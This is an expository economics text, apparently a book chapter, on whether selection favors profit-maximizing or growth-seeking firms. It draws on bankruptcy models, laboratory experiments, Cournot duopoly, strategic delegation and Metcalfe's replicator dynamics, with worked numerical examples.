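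A single round of betting roughly shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 survival-seekers and 100 profit maximizers have $1 each. The survival-seekers refuse to bet. Each profit maximizer bets its dollar on a 40 percent chance of getting $4 and a 60 percent chance of getting nothing. Afterwards, about 40 profit maximizers have $160 between them, while the 100 survival-seekers still have $100. The survival-seekers are now 71 percent of the remaining agents but have only 38 percent of the wealth.

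This result does not carry over directly to Dutta and Radner's firms. Their profit maximizers pay out everything above b*, so their capital stays small, while a surviving hoarder's capital grows without limit. The hoarders therefore win by even more in capital held, but their payouts are worth less to their owners. In the example above, the profit maximizer's payouts are worth $14.3 million and the steady payer's $4.9 million, although the steady payer will probably outlive the profit maximizer by centuries.

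In the simplest version of Dutta and Radner's model, extra capital doesn't raise average earnings, so a firm with a reserve of $100 million does no more business than one with $5 million. Firms that hoard capital gain a larger share of the market only because there are more of them. To take customers from its rivals, a firm would have to spend from its reserve on lower prices or new capacity, which would reduce its protection against bankruptcy.

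### A laboratory test

Selection can favor firms that hoard cash only if some managers hoard it. Oprea (2014), in *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, tested whether people do this by turning Dutta and Radner's model into a game. Each subject controlled an account that started with 40 units of cash and moved up or down at random five times a second, slightly more often up than down. At the start of each period, the subject set a ceiling for the account. The computer paid the subject any cash above the ceiling, and if the account ran out, the subject was bankrupt until the next period. Each period ended at a random moment, and any cash still in the account was lost. This risk gave subjects a reason not to wait for their cash, as interest does in the model.

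The subjects earned money only from these withdrawals, and kept that money even if they went bankrupt. They played 40 periods, so they had many chances to learn. The most profitable ceiling was 7 units in both main versions of the game. An account with that ceiling usually survived until the end of the period in one version, but only 15 percent of the time in the other.

Subjects moved decisively towards the best ceiling when profit and survival went together. When the two conflicted, they kept too much cash in the account throughout the experiment and earned less as a result.

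Caution about money cannot explain the hoarding. Cash in the account was at risk until the subject withdrew it, so a subject who wanted safe earnings should have set a lower ceiling. In the supplement, Oprea calculates that an extremely cautious subject would have withdrawn everything at once and accepted certain bankruptcy. The typical hoarder could have earned more, with less risk to those earnings, by lowering the ceiling. In a related version of the game, bankruptcy affected the subjects' next choice of ceiling even after Oprea allowed for how much they had withdrawn. They seem to have treated survival itself as a sign of success.

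Oprea then tried to remove the bias. He gave 23 subjects four independent accounts each, with one ceiling for all four, and compared them with 11 subjects who had one account. The best ceiling was now 10.84, and an account with that ceiling survived a third of the time. At least one of four such accounts would survive about 80 percent of the time, and subjects with four accounts saw four results from every decision. But after 50 periods, the median ceiling was still 23 with four accounts, against 24.5 with one.

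Another 130 subjects could change their ceiling during a period. The best ceiling was about 11 for some and about 22 for others. When survival was likely, both groups settled near their best ceiling. When survival was unlikely, both groups set similar ceilings that were too high, as though they were no longer responding to what was profitable.

In another version, subjects acted as investors. They chose between two accounts whose ceilings earlier participants had set, and received the withdrawals from the one they picked. Oprea reports that changing the feedback, the numbers or the framing did not eliminate the bias. If real investors share it, they may fund hoarders even when a profit maximizer would pay them more.

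The subjects never competed with one another, so the experiment tests whether hoarders exist, not whether a market selects them. The subjects also had no way to expand, since they could only hold cash or take it out. Their hoarding is evidence that they disliked bankruptcy. That dislike could lead a manager to build up a reserve, but it could equally lead him to refuse a risky expansion.

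## Two rivals whose output affects each other's profit

In the models of bankruptcy, a firm that hoarded cash or overexpanded had no effect on what other firms earned. In a market with few sellers, one firm's expansion affects the others because its extra output lowers the price they all receive. A growth-seeking firm gives up some of its own profit but also reduces its rivals' profit. If the rivals know that it will overproduce, they may cut their own output to keep the price up. Both effects can favor growth-seeking firms over profit maximizers.

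### A market with two sellers

Suppose two firms make the same product. Each chooses its output, and the price falls until buyers take everything. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot analyzed this kind of competition in the 1830s, so economists call it a Cournot duopoly. Let the margin between the price and the unit cost be:

margin = 30 − own output − rival's output

A firm's profit is its output times this margin. The unit cost includes the cost of capital, so a firm with zero profit still earns its investors as much as they could get elsewhere.

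If the rival makes 10 units, a firm earns 99 by making 9 units, 100 by making 10 and 99 by making 11. Two profit maximizers therefore each make 10 units and earn 100. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither firm can raise its profit by changing only its own output.

Now suppose one firm raises its output from 10 to 15. The margin on each unit falls from 10 to 5, so the firm earns 75. Its rival still produces 10 but earns 50, which is 50 less than before. The expanding firm's extra five units sell for more than they cost to make, but they lower the price of its first ten, so its owners are 25 worse off. The firm is growth-seeking because it has expanded further than is good for its owners.

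### Doing better than a rival

Mark Schaffer's argument in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* rests on this difference between the two losses. He took the idea from the biologist W. D. Hamilton's theory of spiteful behavior in small populations of animals. *Convergence in Finite Cournot Oligopoly with Social and Individual Learning* (Vallee and Yildizoglu, 2007) quotes the passage where he does so at length.

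In the duopoly, the gap between the two firms' profits is:

own profit − rival's profit = own output × (30 − own output) − rival's output × (30 − rival's output)

A firm's contribution to the profit gap depends only on its own output and is largest at 15 units. A firm that makes 15 units therefore has a higher profit than a rival that makes any other amount, as long as both receive the same margin. When both make 15, the margin is zero and so are their profits. If one returns to 10 units, its profit rises to 50, but the other's rises to 75. If it instead expands to 20, it loses 100 and the other loses 75. An output of 15 is thus evolutionarily stable when selection compares only these two firms.

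It is less clear that selection compares only these two firms. The firm that earns 75 has less money to reinvest than it had before, and less than profit maximizers in other markets that still earn 100. Being ahead of its rival may be enough if the market has room for only one of them. Suppose each firm also has fixed costs of 60 a year. Two profit maximizers would keep 40 each after paying them. When one firm makes 15 units, it keeps 15 and its rival loses 10 a year, so the rival eventually has to close or change its output.

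A patient profit maximizer might start the same fight. After the rival closes, the survivor can keep making 15 units, the most profitable output for a monopolist, and earn 225 before fixed costs instead of 100. With a cost of capital of 10 percent, this gain justifies giving up 25 a year if the rival closes within 18 years and nobody else enters. A firm that floods its market is therefore not necessarily growth-seeking, though only a growth-seeking firm would do so if the rival were never going to leave.

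### Copying the more profitable firm

Imitation can produce the same result without any closures. Vega Redondo (1996), in *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, considered firms that tend to copy successful behavior and occasionally experiment. He showed that in the long run they all choose the output that would maximize profit if the price were fixed. Economists call this the Walrasian or competitive outcome. In the duopoly, this means each firm produces 15 units and the price equals the unit cost.

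Suppose both firms make 10 units and one of them tries 15. Its profit falls to 75, but the other firm earns only 50, so the other manager copies the larger output. Both firms then earn nothing. If either later tries a different output, it earns less than its rival, so the rival doesn't copy it. Neither manager was trying to grow. They compared their profits and overlooked the fall in price that copying would cause. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extends the result to other kinds of rivalry, including the use of a shared resource such as a fishery.

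Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen (2006), in *Economic Darwinism*, doubted that imitation is a good model of selection among firms, since a company that fires its manager does not hire a clone of a more successful one. In their model, the firm with the lowest profit may switch to any output, but the market still reaches the competitive outcome, which in this example is 15 units each. If both firms make 10 units and one tries 15, the other earns less than its rival, and its next manager may happen to choose 15 too. Once both make 15, a firm that alone tries another output always earns less than its rival and keeps changing its output until it returns to 15. The market can leave this outcome only if both firms experiment at once, which almost never happens when experiments are rare.

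They also found that selection by relative success leads to more of an activity than profit maximizers would choose if it hurts a firm's rivals, and less if it helps them. Selection therefore favors expansion only when the expansion hurts rivals. A firm that expands by training workers whom its rivals later hire, for example, would be at a disadvantage.

The result also depends on whose profits a manager looks at. Suppose both firms make 15 units and earn zero profit. If one manager cuts his output to 10, his profit rises to 50 and his rival's rises to 75. He will keep the lower output if he compares his profit with his own past results, but abandon it if he compares his profit with his rival's. Vallee and Yildizoglu show in general that firms that learn from each other move towards the competitive outcome, while firms that learn from their own experience can, under certain conditions, settle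 at the Nash equilibrium.

Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007) showed in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* that a small difference in costs can also upset the imitation result. Suppose one firm's fixed costs are 2 lower than its rival's, and firms adjust their output in steps of 0.1. Both start at an output of 15. If the low-cost firm tries 14.9, its profit falls by only 0.01 relative to its rival's, so it still earns more. The rival sees this and copies the smaller output, unaware that the lower fixed costs explain the difference. Repeated steps of this kind can bring both firms down to 5 units each. Apesteguia and colleagues proved that if the steps are small enough, every output level the firms could share recurs in the long run.

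### Imitation in the laboratory

Apesteguia and colleagues then tested whether real people are as sensitive to costs as their theorem implies. Forty-five students in London played in fixed groups of three for 60 periods. The price was 120 minus total output, production cost nothing, and each student chose an output between 20 and 40. The three would have earned the most together by making 20 each. The Nash equilibrium was 30 each, and the competitive outcome was 40 each, with zero profit. Nobody told the students how their earnings depended on output, but after every period they saw what the other two had made and earned.

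In seven groups the three subjects were identical, and they made 34.1 units on average. In the other eight, one subject received a fixed bonus of 50 per period, almost 6 percent of the profit at the Nash equilibrium, and average output was 34.7. Profits were about 40 percent below the Nash level in both cases, and the most common choice was 40. Subjects who chose at random would have made about 30, so the average alone is modest evidence of imitation. The large number of choices at 40, where everyone earns nothing, is harder to explain by chance.

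However, the bonus made no significant difference to the subjects, although it raised profits by more than 35 percent in computer simulations of imitators who sometimes experiment. The subjects evidently competed hard when they could see their rivals' results, but they were not simply copying whoever had earned most. Similarly, in two earlier experiments that Apesteguia and colleagues review, subjects who knew only what they needed to find their own best output settled at the Nash equilibrium, while subjects who could also see their rivals' choices and profits produced more.

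Sixty periods may be too few to show where such markets end up. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) ran markets of two and three subjects for 1,200 periods of four seconds each. In the two-person markets, each subject earned 10 points a period at the competitive outcome, 40 at the Nash equilibrium and 69 if both cut output to the minimum. Within 50 periods the markets had become highly competitive, as in earlier experiments. Output then fell, often reaching the Nash level after about 100 periods, and kept falling until the pairs were almost fully colluding and the groups of three had, on average, moved substantially toward collusion.

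The subjects reached this outcome without ever learning their best output. They came to rely on two simple habits. They matched the others' output, and they kept changing their own in the same direction while profit rose and reversed when it fell. A subject who expanded soon found that the others had expanded too, so expanding was no longer profitable.

This is evidence against the idea that imitation permanently locks firms into overproduction. But the subjects could not go bankrupt, and the same people faced each other throughout. If firms set capacity once a year, 50 periods of ruinous competition would last 50 years, and few firms would survive long enough to learn from it.

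### When the rival knows

In the imitation models, a firm does not react to what its rival is trying to do. Now suppose a firm's owners sign a public contract, which the rival's manager can read, promising their own manager a bonus for each unit of output on top of a share of the profit. The bonus need not cost the owners anything, because they can lower the manager's salary to match. Its purpose is to change what the manager aims for.

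Against a rival that makes r units, the manager with the bonus now prefers to make (30 + bonus − r) ÷ 2 units. The profit-maximizing rival knows this and prefers to make half of whatever the first firm leaves of the 30. Both conditions hold together when:

output of the firm with the bonus = 10 + ⅔ × bonus

output of the profit-maximizing rival = 10 − ⅓ × bonus

With a bonus of 7.5, the firm makes 15 units and its rival cuts output to 7.5. The margin is 7.5, so the firm earns 112.5 and the rival 56.25. If the rival had not cut output, the firm would have earned only 75 from its 15 units. The growth-seeking firm earns more than the 100 it would have made as a profit maximizer, so its owners are better off.

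John Vickers published this model in the mid-1980s. Fershtman and Judd published a closely related one in 1987, as did Sklivas separately. Economists call the tactic strategic delegation, because owners hand decisions to someone whose aims differ from their own. Ireland's *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (2006) gives Vickers's solution for any number of firms. With two firms, the best reply to a rival's bonus is a quarter of the difference between 30 and that bonus, or 7.5 if the rival has no bonus. If both sets of owners reason this way, each settles on a bonus of 6. Each firm then makes 12 units at a margin of 6 and earns 72.

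Both sets of owners would be better off if neither had offered a bonus, but a firm that dropped its bonus alone would lose profit. It would make 8 units and earn 64, while its rival would make 14 and earn 112.

The tactic fails if the owners can secretly change the contract. Once the rival has cut its output to 7.5, the owners would like their manager to make 11.25 units, which would earn them almost 127. A rival that expects this instruction will not cut its output in the first place. The rival must believe that the manager will overproduce when the time comes, and a published pay contract is weak evidence of that if the owners can privately override it. A manager known to love size for its own sake, or decision-making software that rivals can inspect, might be more convincing.

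### Why the taste for output lasts

Objectives can compete even if nobody chooses them for strategic reasons. Güth and Peleg (2001), in *When will payoff maximization survive?*, study this process, which they call indirect evolution. The two rivals' objectives determine their outputs, which determine their profits. Objectives that bring more profit then spread through growth or imitation.

Suppose many firms compete in pairs, each pair in its own market, and an objective spreads if the firms pursuing it earn more than the average. The table shows what happens to a rare firm whose objective differs from everyone else's.

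| Rare firm | Other firms usually earn | Rare firm earns if rivals know its objective | Rare firm earns if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 6, among profit maximizers | 100 | 112 | 91 |
| Profit maximizer, among firms with a bonus of 6 | 72 | 64 | 81 |

When rivals can see each other's objectives, growth-seeking spreads among profit maximizers, but not the reverse. Once every firm has a bonus of 6, no other bonus does better. A firm that switched to 7.5 or 4.5, for example, would earn 71.5 instead of 72. The bonus of 6 is therefore evolutionarily stable, even though every firm earns 28 percent less than it would if all of them maximized profit.

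The outcome reverses when objectives are secret. A profit maximizer that enters a population of growth-seekers faces a rival that makes the usual 12 units, because the rival does not know it has met a profit maximizer. The profit maximizer makes 9 units and earns 81. A secret growth-seeker among profit maximizers overproduces, but its rival does not cut output in response, so the growth-seeker earns 91 instead of 100. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) and several others proved versions of this result. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) write in *What to maximize if you must* that these models all show that profit maximization is evolutionarily stable if nobody can observe objectives at all.

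Competitors can usually guess something about a firm's aims from its past behavior, so most real cases lie between perfect information and none. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, each firm receives a noisy signal of its rival's objective, and firms still do not converge on profit maximization. Applied to this duopoly, their formula gives a bias that approaches a bonus of 6 as the two products become close substitutes, the same as with perfect information. They report similar results when objectives are visible in only some encounters. However, the noise in their example is limited, so rivals can always detect a large enough bias. Bias may be harder to detect in a firm whose managers talk about shareholder value while building too many plants.

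### How many firms selection compares

Relative success and visible objectives can operate together, and their strength then depends on which firms a newcomer has to outperform. Ireland assumes an economy with many separate markets like this duopoly. If a firm tries a new policy, the others compare its profit with the average for all other firms, including its direct rival and firms in other markets that it has not affected.

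With two such duopolies, there are four firms, each starting at 10 units. If one firm moves to 15, it earns 75 and its rival earns 50, but the two unaffected firms still earn 100 each. The other three firms average 83, so the policy fails. Moving to only 11 units succeeds, because the firm earns 99 while the others average just under 97. The table gives the stable outcomes, first when selection acts directly on output and then when it acts on bonuses that rivals can see.

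| Firms compared | Output each | Profit each | Visible bonus | Output each with the bonus | Profit each with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 4 | 11.3 | 84 | 9.4 | 13.1 | 49 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 96 | 7.2 | 12.4 | 65 |
| 100 | 10.03 | 99.7 | 6.1 | 12.04 | 71 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 100 | 6 | 12 | 72 |

The advantage of harming a rival almost disappears when selection compares ten firms, because the rival is then only one of nine competitors. The advantage of a visible objective remains however many firms there are, because it raises the firm's own profit. Where objectives are visible, this is therefore the more durable reason for growth-seeking to survive.

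The effective number of firms may be smaller than the actual count because, as Ireland points out, managers may pay more attention to nearby competitors or doubt that a distant firm's results apply to them. If a manager gives her direct rival half of the weight, the outcome is the same as with three firms. Selection on output would then lead to 12 units each, as much as in a large population with visible bonuses. Investors who compare returns across many industries have the opposite effect, because a policy that only damages a neighbor looks bad to them.

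Losses also limit expansion. With fixed costs of 60, two firms that made 15 units each would both lose 60 a year, and other managers would be unlikely to copy them. Ireland therefore adds the condition that a new policy can spread only if the firm that tries it at least breaks even. The two firms would then stop expanding at about 12.6 units each, where their profit is zero.

Firms also gain less from seeking growth when more sellers share the market. With ten sellers and the same demand, profit maximizers would produce 27.3 units in total, compared with 30 under competition. Selection on relative success can still push them to the competitive outcome, but a growth-seeking firm in that market barely differs from a profit maximizer.

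Firms can overspend as well as overproduce. Ireland considers contests in which every firm pays for its effort but only the highest spender wins, as when companies race for a patent or a supply contract. Profit maximizers together spend, on average, the value of the prize. If two firms compare themselves only with each other, selection leads them to spend twice that amount. If the comparison includes ten firms spread over several contests, spending exceeds the value of the prize by 11 percent.

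### Almost any bias can help

Heifetz and colleagues proved that the effect that favors growth-seeking in the duopoly is very general. In almost every game with smoothly variable choices, and for almost every way of distorting a player's aims, some amount of the distortion raises the player's actual payoff if the others can see it. No process that rewards higher payoffs will then lead the whole population to maximize payoffs.

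The reason is that a small departure from the profit-maximizing choice barely reduces profit. Suppose a profit maximizer in the duopoly adopts a bonus of 1. If it keeps the bonus secret, it makes 10.5 units instead of 10 and loses 0.25. If the rival knows about the bonus, the firm gains 3.11. With a bonus of 0.1, the firm loses 0.0025 if the bonus is secret and gains 0.33 if the rival knows about it. Cutting the bonus to one-tenth therefore cuts the gain to about one-tenth but the loss to one-hundredth. When the bias is small enough, the firm always gains more from the rival's reaction than it loses from its own mistake.

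Güth and Peleg found that when two players can see each other's objectives, profit maximization can be stable only if the rival's behavior does not affect the firm's success, or the firm's objective does not affect the rival's behavior. Two monopolists in separate towns meet the first condition, and a wheat farmer among thousands very nearly meets it.

The theorem establishes that some bias survives, but the bias could just as well be towards caution, fairness or small size as towards growth. Whether selection favors a taste for size depends on how rivals react to it. The theorem also gives no definite result for rivals who meet repeatedly, because such games usually have many equilibria and the effect of a bias depends on which one the players are in. The laboratory markets that drifted from overproduction to collusion were games of this kind.

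### Rivals that compete on price

Rivals react differently when firms set prices instead of outputs. Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products. Each chooses its margin over unit cost, and its sales are:

sales = 30 − 2 × own margin + rival's margin

Two profit maximizers each choose a margin of 10, sell 20 units and earn 200. The owners of one firm then publicly give their manager a bonus of 3.75 per unit sold, and the manager cuts the margin to 8 to sell more. This time the rival cuts its own margin to 9.5 to keep its customers instead of retreating, and the firm with the bonus earns only 188.

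The firm would do better with a manager who is penalized for sales than with one who maximizes profit. If the manager's pay falls by 1.36 for each unit sold, he raises the margin, and the rival follows with a smaller increase. Against a profit-maximizing rival, the firm then earns almost 201. When both firms have such managers, their margins are 10.9 and each earns 208. This penalty is the evolutionarily stable objective here, for the same reason that the bonus of 6 was stable in the Cournot duopoly, so when objectives are visible, selection now favors firms that restrain their sales.

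The aggressive firm still earns more than its rival. If one firm cuts its margin from 10 to 7.5 while the other stays at 10, the first earns 187.5 and the second 175. When selection compares only these two firms, both end up with a margin of 7.5 and earn about 169 each. Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen get a similar result in their own model of price competition, where selection pushes prices below the Nash level but not all the way down to cost.

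Growth-seeking firms thus have the best prospects where capacity is slow to build and hard to reverse. When a cement company announces a new plant, it has in effect chosen its output, and its rivals may decide not to build plants of their own. But two shops with full warehouses can only respond to each other's price cuts, so an owner who wanted profit would not hire a manager who put sales ahead of it.

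## Industries in which firms reinvest different shares of profit

In a duopoly, a growth-seeking firm can gain because its output changes what its rival earns or does. It may also gain without affecting its rivals, by reinvesting a larger share of its profit. A less profitable firm can then outgrow a more profitable one. This could not happen in the 120-year comparison of firms earning 10 and 8 percent, because both reinvested all their profit.

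### The equation for market share

The economist Stanley Metcalfe applied replicator dynamics to competition between firms in *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process* (1994) and in a later book, *Evolutionary Economics and Creative Destruction* (1998). In continuous form, which treats firms as reinvesting all the time instead of once a year, the rule is:

change in share per year = share × (firm's growth rate − average growth rate)

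The average weights each firm by its market share. The firm's own share appears in front because the same growth rate adds more capacity to a large firm than to a small one. A firm that grows two percentage points faster than the average gains 0.2 percentage points of market share a year if it holds 10 percent of the market, and one point if it holds 50 percent.

So far this is only arithmetic, and it holds for any group of firms. Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini (2019), in *Replicator dynamics in value chains*, set out the economic assumption that Metcalfe's model adds. All firms sell the same product at one price, and each grows by investing part of its profit:

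growth rate = reinvestment rate × (price − unit cost)

Suppose the firms make roof tiles that sell for $1, and the capacity to make one more tile a year costs $1. A firm with a unit cost of 90 cents, not counting the cost of capital, then earns 10 cents a year on each dollar of capacity. If it reinvests half of that, it grows by 5 percent a year. When every firm has the same reinvestment rate, the two equations combine into:

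change in share per year = share × reinvestment rate × (average unit cost − firm's unit cost)

Price does not affect which firms gain market share, because a higher price makes every firm grow faster by the same amount. The firm with the lowest cost always wins, and the reinvestment rate only determines how quickly.

Jack Downie described this process in *The Competitive Process* (1958). He called the movement of market share towards efficient firms the transfer mechanism. He saw competition as a balance between this and an innovation mechanism, through which firms change their methods and therefore their efficiency ranking. Nightingale (1997), in *Anticipating Nelson and Winter*, argues that Downie's theory contained much of what Nelson and Winter made famous in 1982. Downie assumed that all firms wanted to grow, and explained differences in their growth by their ability to gain customers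 and capacity.

That supposition leaves out growth-seeking firms. Metcalfe notes that economists from Alfred Marshall through Downie to Nelson and Winter have usually modeled rival firms as differing only in unit cost. In *Investment in the Theory of Evolutionary Competition* (2010), he also lets their propensity to invest vary, and finds that selection then works in a fundamentally different way.

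### Fisher's principle

Metcalfe took his main result from a theorem about natural selection that the biologist and statistician R. A. Fisher proved in 1930. In the version for firms, a firm's fitness is its growth rate, and average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance of fitness, with larger firms given more weight in both.

The proof takes three lines. If each firm's growth rate stays the same, the average can change only because market shares change:

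change in average growth = sum of (change in share × growth)

= sum of (share × (growth − average) × growth)

= sum of (share × (growth − average)²)

The second line substitutes the equation for market share. The third subtracts the average growth rate from the last term, which changes nothing because the gaps between firms' growth rates and the average, weighted by share, add up to zero. The result is the variance.

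Selection is thus fastest when firms differ most. As the fastest-growing firm takes over, the variance shrinks towards zero and selection slows.

If firms differ only in unit cost, the same steps show that average unit cost falls at a rate equal to the reinvestment rate times the variance of unit cost. This is the most precise form of Friedman's argument that competition makes the industry more efficient every year until only the most efficient firm is left.

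### Winning with a lower return

Now let reinvestment rates differ. With tile capacity at $1 per tile, a firm's profit margin in cents is also its percentage return on capital, and its fitness is the product of two numbers:

fitness = profit margin × reinvestment rate

Firm A, a profit maximizer, builds only on good sites, which are next to clay pits and where a tile costs 90 cents to make. Ordinary sites are plentiful, but a tile made there costs 93 cents, so investment in them returns only 7 percent, less than the 8 percent cost of capital. A can find enough good sites to expand by 4 percent a year, so it reinvests 40 percent of its profit in them and pays the rest to its owners. Firm B, which seeks growth, builds on ordinary sites and reinvests 90 percent of its profit in more of them.

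| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Return on capital | 10% | 7% |
| Share of profit reinvested | 40% | 90% |
| Growth per year | 4% | 6.3% |
| First year's payout per $100 of capital | $6.00 | $0.70 |
| Present value of all payouts per $100 of capital | $150 | $41 |

B eventually outgrows A, even though it is much worse for its owners. If B starts with 10 percent of the market, A is nine times as large, and B gains on it at 2.3 percent a year. B therefore catches up in ln(9)/0.023, or about 96 years. (If the firms reinvested only once a year, it would take about 100.) After another 96 years, B holds 90 percent of the market.

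As in the 120-year race, the cost of capital determines which firm counts as growth-seeking, but not which one wins. If capital cost 5 percent, B would be right to reinvest, and A should have accepted the ordinary sites it turned down.

Metcalfe, Ramlogan and Uyarra (2002) write in *Economic Development and the Competitive Process* that a relatively inefficient firm can gain market share from a more efficient one if it is better at investing, and that many profitable firms decline because they are unable or unwilling to expand with their market. Small firms often choose to stay small even when they are very profitable. Similarly, Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2014) point out in *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow* that the firm with the lowest unit cost need not be the fittest when profit and investment are imperfectly correlated.

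### Growth rises while efficiency falls

Fisher's principle still holds between A and B. When each has half the market, average growth is 5.15 percent and each firm's growth differs from it by 1.15 percentage points. The variance is 0.0115 squared, or about 0.00013, so average growth rises by about 0.013 percentage points a year.

But B is taking 0.575 percentage points of market share from A each year, and its return on capital is three points lower than A's. The industry's average return started at 9.7 percent, when B had a tenth of the market. At this point it is 8.5 percent and falling by about 0.017 points a year toward 7 percent. Selection is making the industry grow faster but use its capital less efficiently. The principle implies only that average growth will rise, and efficiency rises with it only if the more efficient firms also grow faster.

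An equation by George Price, which Holm and colleagues use, covers both cases. It splits the change in the average of any characteristic into the effect of selection and the effect of change within the firms themselves. The selection effect is the covariance between the characteristic and fitness. When the characteristic is fitness itself, this covariance is the variance of fitness, which gives Fisher's principle. When the characteristic is the return on capital, the covariance between A and B is negative, so the average falls.

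Efficiency is still an advantage among growth-seeking firms, because they have to compete with one another. Suppose a third firm has access to the same sites as A but reinvests 90 percent of its profit, first in good sites and then in ordinary ones. Its average return settles at about 8.6 percent and it grows by about 7.7 percent a year, so it eventually displaces both A and B.

Holm and colleagues simulated this effect with 100 firms that each had three characteristics. When two of these were strongly correlated, the average of one often rose even though firms with more of it grew more slowly, other things equal. In their example, administrative departments have a best size, but selection also favors low wage costs. If firms with larger departments tend to have higher wage costs, the average department may shrink below its best size, and an observer would then be wrong to assume that competition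 had found the right size.

Average efficiency can fall even when every firm has the same reinvestment rate. Cantner and colleagues modeled chains of firms in which each supplier sells to only one customer, and only the firms at the end of the chains compete for consumers. Each supplier therefore grows at the same rate as its customer. If the chain with the lowest total cost includes an inefficient supplier, that supplier takes over its own market, and the average cost there may rise.

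### What could stop B

B wins only if it can keep finding ordinary sites forever. If its return dropped below 4.4 percent while A's stayed at 10, B would grow more slowly than A and start to lose share. Fast growth might itself lower B's return, since Holm and colleagues mention that growing firms may have to offer higher wages to attract workers. B would lose its growth advantage if rapid hiring added 2.6 cents to the cost of a tile, which is less than 3 percent of its unit cost. The advantage is therefore fragile, even though it looks decisive over a century.

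B's owners could also demand higher payouts. If they raised payouts from 10 to 43 percent of profit, B would stop outgrowing A. They have good reason to go further, since $100 of B's capital would be worth $87.50 to them if B paid out all its profit, instead of $41, but they may not be able to force the managers to do so. A's owners already receive 60 percent of its profit, and B's lead would shrink if they invested that money in other tile makers with good sites.

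Borrowing helps efficient firms more than it helps B. A has no use for a loan, because it already builds on every good site it can find. But suppose a newcomer finds plenty of good sites and borrows $50 at 8 percent for every $100 of its own capital. It earns $15 on the $150, pays $4 in interest and can grow by 11 percent a year. If B borrowed in the same proportion, it would earn $10.50 and have $6.50 left after interest. The loan would make B larger at once, but B would then grow by just under 5.9 percent a year instead of 6.3, because every borrowed dollar costs more than it earns. With a working loan market, B can therefore win only if good sites are scarce for everyone.

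### When new capacity lowers the price

The price of a tile is unlikely to stay at $1 for 96 years because capacity would outgrow demand, as in the 120-year race. Each one-cent drop in the price reduces A's growth by 0.4 percentage points and B's by 0.9, because B reinvests more of every cent it earns. At 95.4 cents, both firms grow by about 2.2 percent a year, and at any lower price A grows faster.

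Suppose both firms keep their reinvestment rates fixed, and the price always settles where capacity grows as fast as demand. The firm that can grow as fast as demand at the lower price then takes over the market, because the other firm grows more slowly than demand at that price.

| Growth of demand per year | Price at which A keeps up | Price at which B keeps up | Eventual winner |
|---|---|---|---|
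| 0% | 90.0 cents | 93.0 cents | A |
| 1% | 92.5 cents | 94.1 cents | A |
| 2% | 95.0 cents | 95.2 cents | A |
| 3% | 97.5 cents | 96.3 cents | B |
| 4% | 100.0 cents | 97.4 cents | B |

Firms gain share in a stagnant market through low cost, and in a growing market also through willingness to invest. Even where B wins, the falling price slows its growth. If demand grows by 4 percent a year, B takes about 127 years to go from 10 percent of the market to half. The firms' average growth rate stays at 4 percent throughout because it has to match the growth in demand. Metcalfe stated Fisher's principle for a constant environment, but here the environment changes, and the fall in both firms' growth rates cancels the gain from selection.

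However, the table shows A expanding at prices where a profit maximizer would stop. Below 98 cents, even a good site returns less than the 8 percent cost of capital, so A should stop building and pay all its profit to its owners. B, the less efficient firm, keeps building at any price above 93 cents because it still has some profit to reinvest, so only B expands between 93 and 98 cents.

A's existing plants still earn more than B's, but A's market share falls as demand grows, and falls further when its plants wear out and it does not replace them. At 93 cents B can no longer expand, but A has no reason to build either. When demand grows and the price recovers slightly, B builds and A does not. A falling price therefore protects an efficient firm that always reinvests the same share of its profit, but it may drive out an efficient firm that builds only when it can earn its cost of capital.

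### When growth or size lowers cost

So far, a firm's unit cost has not depended on its size or growth rate, but with increasing returns it does. The equation for market share keeps the same form, but firms' fitness now changes as they compete, and their ranking may change too. The second term of Price's equation, which represents change within firms, is no longer zero. Average growth can rise faster than Fisher's principle predicts, because firms' own costs are falling while market share shifts between them.

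Which firm benefits from falling costs depends on what makes them fall. In Mazzucato's model, in *A computational model of economies of scale and market share instability*, how fast a firm's costs fall depends on its market share. Cantner and colleagues use a simple version in which costs fall at a fixed rate multiplied by the firm's share. Suppose that rate is 1 percent a year and the price of a tile stays at $1. A starts with 90 percent of the market, so its costs at first fall by 0.9 percent a year and B's by 0.1 percent. B's share peaks at about 11 percent after about eleven years, and A grows faster from then on. If they had started with equal shares, their costs would at first have fallen at the same percentage rate, and B's lead in growth would have widened because B reinvests more of what it saves.

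Metcalfe's 1994 article distinguishes several kinds of increasing returns and connects selection to a principle associated with the economists Nicholas Kaldor and Petrus Verdoorn, that productivity improves faster where output grows faster. Applied to single firms, the principle favors B from the start, however small B is. If each 1 percent of growth cuts a firm's unit cost by 0.1 percent, B's cost falls below A's in about eight years. By then B earns more than 12 percent on all its plants, including those that did not at first earn their cost of capital.

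## Owners who save more than others

Tile maker A loses market share to B because it pays 60 percent of its profit to its owners. But if capital markets work well, those owners can invest the money in other firms. Their wealth then depends on how much they save and how well they invest. It doesn't matter which firms retain their profit, as long as no firm wastes it.

If Birch, for example, pays out the $60 million that it could invest at only 5 percent, it will be smaller, but its owners will be richer because they can earn 10 percent elsewhere. If Birch's remaining projects also returned 10 percent, the payout would not change the owners' wealth.

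Extending this reasoning, Blume and Easley argue that if all investors forecast correctly and can trade claims on every possible event, they never fund a firm that fails to maximize profit, so Friedman's conclusion holds immediately. If some investors are mistaken, they may fund such a firm, and its survival then depends on whether they keep their wealth.

### Fifty years at 8 percent

Suppose two owners each start with $1 million and earn 8 percent a year. The spender consumes half of his returns, and the saver consumes nothing.

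| Year | Spender's wealth | Saver's wealth | Saver's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
| 10 | $1.5 million | $2.2 million | 59% |
| 25 | $2.7 million | $6.8 million | 72% |
| 50 | $7.1 million | $46.9 million | 87% |
| 100 | $50.5 million | $2,200 million | 98% |

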